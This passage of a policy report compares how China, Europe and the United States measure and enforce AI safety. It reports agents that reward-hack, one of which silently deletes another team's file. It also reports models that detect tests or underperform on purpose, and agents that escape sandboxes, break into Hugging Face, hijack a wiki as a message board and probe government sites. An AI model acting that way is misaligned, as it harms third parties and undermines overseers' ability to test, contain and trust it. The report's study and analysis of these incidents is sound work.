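The best-designed comparison of political censorship is probably *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu. They asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions many times each, which matters because a chatbot may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%.

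HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes a much smaller test. HRIC, a human rights group that campaigns against Chinese censorship, asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to assess Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, and to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989. The model suggested changing the subject, but it gave a direct and detailed answer when asked to assess Donald Trump. The test is too small to measure how often Kimi K3 avoids political questions, but it shows that restrictions on political content persist in a model that competes with the best American ones.

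Chinese law cannot fully explain such refusals. HRIC also reports a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions. Ten leading models, including some from outside China, refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning restrictive countries and 14% of those concerning more permissive ones. Some models would criticise British or American leaders but not Chinese ones. Their makers may be trying to avoid trouble abroad, or the models may have learned from training data that censors had already shaped. The refusal rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

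None of these studies measures systemic risk. An American model that accurately describes the Tiananmen massacre would fail a Chinese content test, but that result would not show whether the model could help to build a weapon. There is, however, some evidence that the two kinds of safety affect each other. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a subject that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line might have had this side effect. This explanation is a guess, and CrowdStrike has a commercial interest because it sells protection against insecure code. It would still be worth testing on newer models, because if it is correct, content training can make a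 model's other work less safe.

### Agents that cheat

In one of Gray Swan's tests, an AI agent was asked to free up space on a shared computer system. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A content test would not have flagged this, because the agent produced no forbidden words.

The example comes from a test of reward hacking described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Reward hacking means getting a good score by fooling the scoring system or breaking the rules instead of doing the job. In this test, Gray Swan, a security startup, runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, alongside tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

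| Model | Chemical safeguards: attacks that succeed | Biological safeguards: attacks that succeed | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The measures rank these three models in the same order, which is mild evidence that developers who are careful about one thing are also careful about others. But a single developer's models can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the worst result of all. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot also did poorly. The differences among the best-scoring models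 probably come from very few cheating runs, so the gap between 1% and 60% is much more informative than the one between 0.8% and 1.1%.

The safeguard figures understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, because they give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance each time would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. At 5.7%, it would take 12 attempts to reach the same odds. In practice, a company may notice the repeated attempts and close the account.

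Some evidence supports the claim in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also looking for a way to score well on a test. But an agent that deletes a colleague's file is still much less dangerous than one that nobody can shut down, and Gray Swan's score cannot show how many models would progress from the first behavior to the second.

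A rate measured on one agent at a time may also understate the rate among agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

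Catching the cheat did not help much, since 34% of the agents that saw a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer cheated anyway. Cheating also carried over to new problems, at a rate of 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A regulator who tested each agent separately would miss this pattern, and companies now commonly run agents in teams.

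Cheating also distorts the capability tests themselves. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked the records of 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so the scores overstated how well the models could do the work honestly. (A model that finds the answers by breaking into the test system has arguably shown a different dangerous skill.)

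### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score and checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical judgement. A developer could therefore raise a model's safety score by making the model bigger and then announce progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

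A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful. People who want truthful answers benefit when a better model makes fewer mistakes, even if no safety work caused the improvement. But the score is misleading when a company or a regulator treats it as evidence of extra safety work. China's content test has a little of this problem, because two of its 31 risks are gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, and a more capable model would do better on both without any attention to safety.

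For dangerous knowledge the relationship is reversed, because a model that knows more biology also knows more that a terrorist could use. This is a reason to publish capability and safety scores separately, as Concordia AI does. Its 2025 results suggest that its safety scores measure more than capability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had far higher capability scores than other models but roughly the same safety scores.

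The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, now publishes a dashboard with its own risk index. In late 2025 the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model because it had the lowest score on that index. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one number, especially since Hendrycks helped to show how much a safety score can hide.

### Models that recognise a test

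All these tests depend on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that laboratory studies and developers' own tests have found that some models can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. According to *AI safety*, from the news digest AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, and Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that monitoring is advancing too slowly to keep up with models.

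A model might reason that it is probably being evaluated and still behave exactly as it otherwise would, but testers can no longer assume this. The possible error depends on the test. In a capability evaluation, a model could deliberately do badly, so that its developer underestimates its abilities, while in a behaviour test it could be more honest than usual.

Content regulators can more easily catch a model that behaves differently in tests than regulators of systemic risk can. If a chatbot gives approved answers to official test questions and forbidden ones to everybody else, users will soon post the forbidden ones online. But if a model hides its skill at hacking, there may be no sign of that skill until the model uses it.

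Testers can respond by gathering other kinds of evidence, including records of how a company's staff use its models. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, did this for its first Frontier Risk Report. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. This conclusion is tentative, and METR depends on the companies' goodwill for access. But a content test could not have produced the finding, because it concerns models that the public had never used.

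## What regulators did in routine enforcement and after incidents

Regulators had been using content and consumer law against AI companies for years before the new frontier rules had their first real test. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other parties' computers several times, which made their misbehavior a matter for regulators and not just for the companies where it began.

### Filings, clean-ups and penalties in China

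The CAC reported that 302 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025. By then, another 306 products had completed a simpler registration for apps that run on somebody else's filed model. Companies evidently take the duty to file seriously. But the CAC names only the services that pass, so the totals are little help in judging how hard the test is.

The CAC also runs clean-up campaigns, in which officials and platforms spend a few months on one kind of abuse. A campaign against the misuse of AI began in April 2025. The targets of its first phase included undressing tools, voice cloning without consent, services that had skipped filing and missing labels. In June the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts, and had removed over 960,000 items of content. Action against a product could range from a warning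 to removal, and the CAC did not say how many of the items involved pornography, fraud or politics.

Individual penalties can be mild. In 2024, an internet office in Chongqing warned a local company that had offered a ChatGPT-based service without filing, and made it stop. Criminal penalties are much harsher. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit, because users had sexual conversations with its characters. One developer was sentenced to four years, and both appealed.

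### Content and consumer cases in Europe and the United States

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, after a two-year case. It ordered X, Elon Musk's social network, to pay €120 million for misleading blue check marks, a poor database of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. In Britain, Ofcom fined the company behind a "nudification" site £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check visitors' ages. Neither regulator had yet fined anyone for AI images.

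American authorities have mostly relied on consumer law. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification sites under California's unfair competition law. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, announced five AI cases together in September 2024. One was against DoNotPay, which paid $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without checking whether it worked as well as a human one.

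The most instructive of the five cases is the FTC's order that Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, stop offering a feature that could produce customer reviews in bulk. Two commissioners dissented, one objecting that the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted such a review. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside. If the agency will not punish a company merely for offering a tool that could write fake reviews, it would have trouble using the same law against a company whose model could damage a power grid.

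### Fines under frontier rules

Few frontier AI rules could have led to a fine by December 2026, mainly those of the EU and California. China has no binding frontier rules, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and South Korea's ministry promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's grace period ended on 2 August 2026. The most prominent cases since then have involved OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had not opened a formal investigation in either case by early December, so it could not have fined either company over its escaped agents.

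In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had left out safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were needed only when a model could also work on its own for long periods. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

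The dispute over what OpenAI had meant illustrates what happens when a law lets companies write their own promises. Coverage of the 2026 incidents mentions no fine under either law. A first fine would be big news, so it is unlikely that one was issued, though not impossible.

### Sexual images made with Grok

From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The scale is not in serious doubt, although the group is not neutral, since X had sued it in 2023. The group worked from a random sample of 20,000 images, only about 100 of which appeared to show children, so the estimate of 23,000 could be off by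 a fifth from chance alone.

Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general sent xAI a letter on 16 January demanding that it stop. X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. About two weeks after the scandal began, it said that it would no longer let Grok edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

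On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. The investigation partly concerned whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before launching them, which the Act requires when a new feature is likely to have a critical impact. Content law can therefore impose duties before a release too, although this one did not prevent the harm.

The investigations also showed that a regulator's power over a platform might not extend to the AI model. Ofcom could investigate X because people shared the images there, but said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate app and website. In March 2026, a Dutch court acted against the developer itself, ordering xAI to stop generating undressed images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day if it did not comply. The EU's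 own ban on systems that make such images took effect in December 2026, eleven months after the scandal.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

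OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that someone could have raised the alarm much earlier. In late May, one of the company's teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July because an internal server was overloaded, but the leaders in charge of the incident did not know what the message board meant. They had the server rebuilt and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had found new ways out. A regulator that depends on a developer's reports will learn of a danger only after the right people at the developer have understood it.

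The agents obtained limited private data and credentials from Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said in a later update that the agents had also used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

#### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in. It is disputed whether the company had to, because the agents ran mainly on a model that it never meant to release. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Within days of the disclosure, two American lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), reached a similar view of reporting rules in general. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, they took the case as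 evidence that companies need stronger duties to share information.

Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software library, in May. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company had filed no formal report. Earlier in September, the Commission had warned the industry to take reporting seriously.

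In another incident, agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had. Most likely, OpenAI filed late. The Next Web also points out that the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so none of the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice clearly applied. A regulator would want to hear about a near miss like this before something worse happens.

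#### The Commission's questions

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies.

By October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Virkkunen said publicly that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

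Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry as a test of whether the AI Act covers at all models that escape during testing. MLex (2026) reports that politicians and lawyers have asked whether the Act needs amending to cover them.

Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU, according to the report. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. On that timetable, a formal case would come five or six months after OpenAI's disclosure, compared with about a month for Grok. The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission could not enforce these rules until August and has to argue about whether they apply.

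A company's own compliance plan also affects how easily the Commission can prove a breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, covers models it has released to others. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight. The July agents arguably fit that exception, but the Commission would have to make that case.

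#### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The FTC relied on consumer law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began over the summer. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and, Axios reported, from people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

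The agency is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a misleading claim or omission that matters to consumers. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

Neither branch fits an escaped agent well. A deception claim would work if a company had told its customers that it kept its models securely contained when it knew otherwise, but not if it had promised nothing about containment. An unfairness claim would require the FTC to show substantial injury to consumers, and the main victim, Hugging Face, was another technology company. Its users could count as consumers, but the agents obtained only limited private data. The subpoenas may be more valuable for the documents they produce than for any resulting case, since no federal law requires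 frontier developers to open their records to a safety regulator.

### OpenAI's pauses and its safety cases

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice. It announced on 18 August that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to a pause at that level. The company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the break-in had made them more urgent.

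So a voluntary commitment caused a leading company to stop. On the same day, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). There are good reasons to update a document written when the dangers were hypothetical, but a company that can rewrite its own policy can also remove the part that made it stop. Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

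The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web during training found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, and later that week it halted all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company halted training hours after disclosing a separate problem, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. On the Department of Education's site, agents found keys meant for software developers, though they collected only public data. In another case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Transluce, a group that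 evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

By this time OpenAI was using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They are common in industries such as nuclear power and rail. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's argument rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The September escape showed that the first assumption was false. Writing the assumption down could not make it true, but it let staff see at once which part of the argument had failed and which work depended on it.

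The pause ended on 1 October. In a November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said it now trains frontier models with no live internet access and can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Kwon and Casper wanted the law to require controls of this kind for internal models.

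OpenAI itself decided when to begin and end both pauses. No American regulator had a clear power to order either pause. Asked that same week about slowing AI down, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI expects to have to pause again. Next time a competitor may be close behind, and federal law would not stop OpenAI from continuing.

### Kimi K3 and the British sandbox

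In early August 2026, Moonshot's flagship model, Kimi K3, used a configuration mistake in a closed test environment to reach the internet, where it found the solution to its task on GitHub. Britain's AI Security Institute had developed the environment. The American cybersecurity company Frontier Security reported the escape, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*.

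This was a much smaller event than the break-in at Hugging Face. Anadolu's *Çinli yapay zeka modeli "Kimi K3", İngiltere hükümetinin test ortamından kaçmayı başardı* reports that the model entered no third party's systems without permission, and that Frontier Security's chief executive blamed a gap in the environment rather than any sophisticated attack. A joint British and American evaluation in July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), had already put the model "significantly below" the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills. The escape is slightly worrying because it means that a model does not need to be among the best hackers to get out of a badly configured test. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) mentions similar breaches involving models from Anthropic,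 OpenAI and Meta.

Hardly any rule applied. The British institute cannot penalise anyone. China's generative AI measures require Moonshot to control what a public chatbot says, and the model seems to behave as Beijing wants in this respect, since it avoided HRIC's questions about Chinese politics. The questions in China's filing test would not reveal whether an agent stays inside its sandbox. The EU's AI Act could apply if the model is on the European market and belongs in the systemic-risk category. Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which could include a Chinese company, but she did not name any.

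Chinese officials seem to have said little publicly about the escape. A Reuters article in The Straits Times on 14 September, about how China is preparing for a loss of control, discusses the escape but quotes no official response, though it quotes the minister of state security on the dangers of American models. The silence is not surprising, because nobody was hurt and the news reflected badly on a national champion. The CAC could also have questioned Moonshot in private.

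The White House was more concerned about where Kimi K3's abilities came from. According to HRIC, its science adviser accused Moonshot in July of building the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and said the scale of the copying might warrant sanctions. The dispute is about property and competition, and sanctions would not make the model safer.

OpenAI locked away the parameters of its July model, which was mainly responsible, and ended its researchers' access to it. Moonshot could not have done the same with Kimi K3, because anyone can download it.

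### Where existing law was enough

| | Grok's images | OpenAI's agents | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed | The people in the pictures | Hugging Face and the holders of some other accounts | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Content law | Covered X, and Grok's separate app less clearly | Gave regulators nothing to remove | Gave regulators nothing to remove |
| Consumer law | Could reach the company that offered the tool | Only if the company misled or seriously injured consumers | Hardly at all |
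| Frontier rules | Mostly beside the point | The EU's AI Act, though its reach is disputed | The EU's AI Act, if the model falls in the category |

Existing law worked best for Grok because each picture had an identifiable victim and a platform that could take it down. It worked badly for the agents, partly because they produced no forbidden content. Consumer law also applies when a company has misled or injured a customer, and the organisations that the agents broke into had no dealings with the developer.

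Ordinary computer crime law does not easily fill the gap either. The main American hacking statute applies to someone who intentionally gets into a computer without permission. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face, and probably no one did. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, which does not depend on intent, but a lawsuit would compensate for damage already done and would not force a developer to report its near misses.

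Under European privacy law, if the agents had taken personal data in a way that put people at risk, Hugging Face would have had 72 hours from discovering the breach to notify a data protection authority. It could therefore have faced a clearer deadline than the company whose agents broke in, even though it was the victim.

### Why the counts mislead

The number of deletions or inquiries depends heavily on how common each harm is and how easily an outsider can see it. Comparing the CAC's 960,000 deletions with a handful of inquiries into escaped agents therefore does not show that content is by far the more serious problem, or that regulators are ignoring systemic risk.

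In an invented example, people post a million illegal AI images in a year and AI agents escape four times. A regulator acts on 1% of the images and 50% of the escapes, which comes to 10,000 actions over images and two over agents. The regulator acted on images 5,000 times as often, although it dealt with a much larger share of the escapes. Neither count shows how much damage each image or escape did.

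The distortion is worse because some incidents are easier to see than others. People saw Grok's pictures as soon as it posted them, and those shown in them could complain. The RubyGems activity took place in May and became public four months later, when outside researchers described it. The first break-in at Hugging Face came to light because the victim was a technology company with a security team able to catch it, whereas a small hospital might not have noticed.

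The age of the rules also matters. The CAC has enforced online content rules for more than a decade, while the EU has been able to enforce its frontier duties for only four months. The Commission's first fine against X took two years, so a frontier fine in 2026 would have been unusually quick even if everyone had agreed that the law applied.

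## Surveys, company commitments and country comparisons

The number of enforcement cases is a poor guide to which AI risks people consider most serious, so researchers have also surveyed people directly. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI experts seem almost indifferent to catastrophe when asked one way, but most of them think it deserves concern when asked another way.

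### How the question changes the ranking

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, ran what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, about 4% of those invited. Of the respondents who named a country, 29% were based in the EU, 25% in the United States and 8% in China. The survey was only in English.

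One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 9% of the answers mentioned misinformation, 4% alignment and control, and 3% existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology. But respondents were asked for only one worry, so many who didn't mention existential risk may still take it seriously. The most common category, malicious use (11%), could also include systemic risks, such as a terrorist asking AI for help with a pathogen.

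The same researchers also chose negative impacts from a list, and disinformation came first, ahead of the use of data without consent and cybercrime. The British public had picked the same top three in an official survey in 2023.

An agree-or-disagree question gives a very different impression. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". That statement is easy to agree with, because agreeing commits respondents to nothing and doesn't require them to weigh catastrophic risks against other concerns. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

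In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked one panel two kinds of question. They consulted 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's anonymous answers between rounds. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If governments and companies did nothing new, they put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. All the experts then picked their top three concerns from the full list of 24 risks. Deliberate disinformation and dangerous capabilities were nearly tied, at 22.1% and 21.6%.

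The catastrophe figures are less alarming than they look, partly because a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and so did more than a million deaths, which most people would consider far worse. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. And 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears about AI in people's own words from 330 participants matched to the US population. Participants mentioned job losses 144 times, misinformation 55 times and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times.

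A comparable survey of the Chinese public is hard to find. The nearest is the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the students were most concerned about surveillance, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. They attend China's two leading universities and were reached through campus message boards, so they are not typical of the country.

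Polls of the general public in China mostly measure optimism about AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University figures showing that more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The article suggests that among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same from outside. A general question about benefits also does not show which harms people expect.

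| Who answered | What they had to do | Misinformation | Loss of control or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,260 AI researchers | Name one greatest worry | 9% | 4% alignment and control; 3% existential risk |
| 111 AI experts | Agree or disagree with a statement | Not in the statement | 78% agreed that researchers should be concerned |
| 272 AI risk experts | Pick three of 24 risks | 22% disinformation | 22% dangerous capabilities |
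| 330 Americans | Describe their fears | 55 mentions | 49 mentions |
| 1,028 Chinese students | Rate listed concerns | Second | Third (existential risk) |

AI rules match public concerns only loosely. Misinformation ranks fairly high however surveys ask the question, and all seven jurisdictions compared earlier have binding content rules. But in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Americans rated eight possible effects of AI and were most concerned about realistic fakes that manipulate an election, which the First Amendment makes hard to ban. Almost 40% were "extremely concerned" about them. In China, none of the main AI rules is chiefly about surveillance, the students' top concern. Neither content safety rules nor frontier rules cover job losses, the most common American fear.

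### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge organised by an industry alliance. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by publishing frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. By June 2026, none of the three Chinese companies in the main international comparison, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had published such a framework.

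People who visited the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 came away with a similar impression. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. At the same conference, Xi Jinping made what DigiChina's *Forum* describes as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions make matters worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut corners on testing. They may be right, but they also want the chips and so have a reason to argue against the restrictions.

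Some Chinese companies took new safety steps in the autumn. Concordia AI reported that Z.ai staged the release of its model GLM-5.3 in September, ByteDance set up a new safety department in mid-October, and Moonshot placed limits on cyber offence in Kimi two weeks later. China's binding rules on generative AI do not specifically require any of these steps, so the companies were going beyond the filing procedure. They may have been responding to official guidance or to the summer's escapes. They may also have had foreign customers in mind, since Graylin and colleagues found that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad.

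How much these steps achieve depends on the details. In a staged release, some users get access before others, which gives the developer time to find problems. That time is especially valuable if the developer plans to publish the parameters. For example, any limits on Moonshot's own service do not apply to downloaded copies of Kimi K3. A safety department could spend most of its time on banned content, and its existence does not show that anyone there tests for loss of control or could stop a release.

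### What the published frameworks are worth

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists five companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Its reviewers were unimpressed by most of the frameworks. Few thresholds are measurable, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do.

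OpenAI then paused some of its training in August 2026, as its framework required, so at least one of these frameworks constrained a company more than its critics expected. The index covers neither the pause nor the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

A framework can also define a risk so narrowly that hardly anything counts. NAVER, a South Korean company, has two categories of risk, loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). An agent that broke into another company's servers would fall far short of that definition. NAVER scored only 25% for its coverage of known risks, partly because its framework leaves out nuclear weapons and manipulation.

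California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, so part of the gap between American and Chinese companies reflects a difference in law. A Chinese company that published no framework may not have broken any Chinese rule.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six results to get an overall score.

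| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

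The other three areas are risk assessment, governance and accountability, and information sharing. "Current harms" is the area closest to content safety. It includes safety benchmarks and incidents such as Grok generating sexual images, but also privacy and military use. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling far more powerful systems.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta and xAI on current harms and lower on frameworks. This is roughly what one would expect, since the Chinese government tests content and does not require frontier plans. The evidence is weak, though, because DeepSeek works under the same rules and got a D-.

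The overall score can hide a failing grade in an area that matters to the reader. A company with a B in five areas and an F in existential safety would average 2.5 and come second, even if the reviewers thought it had no serious plan for controlling its most powerful systems. Small differences in score also mean little. For example, the institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

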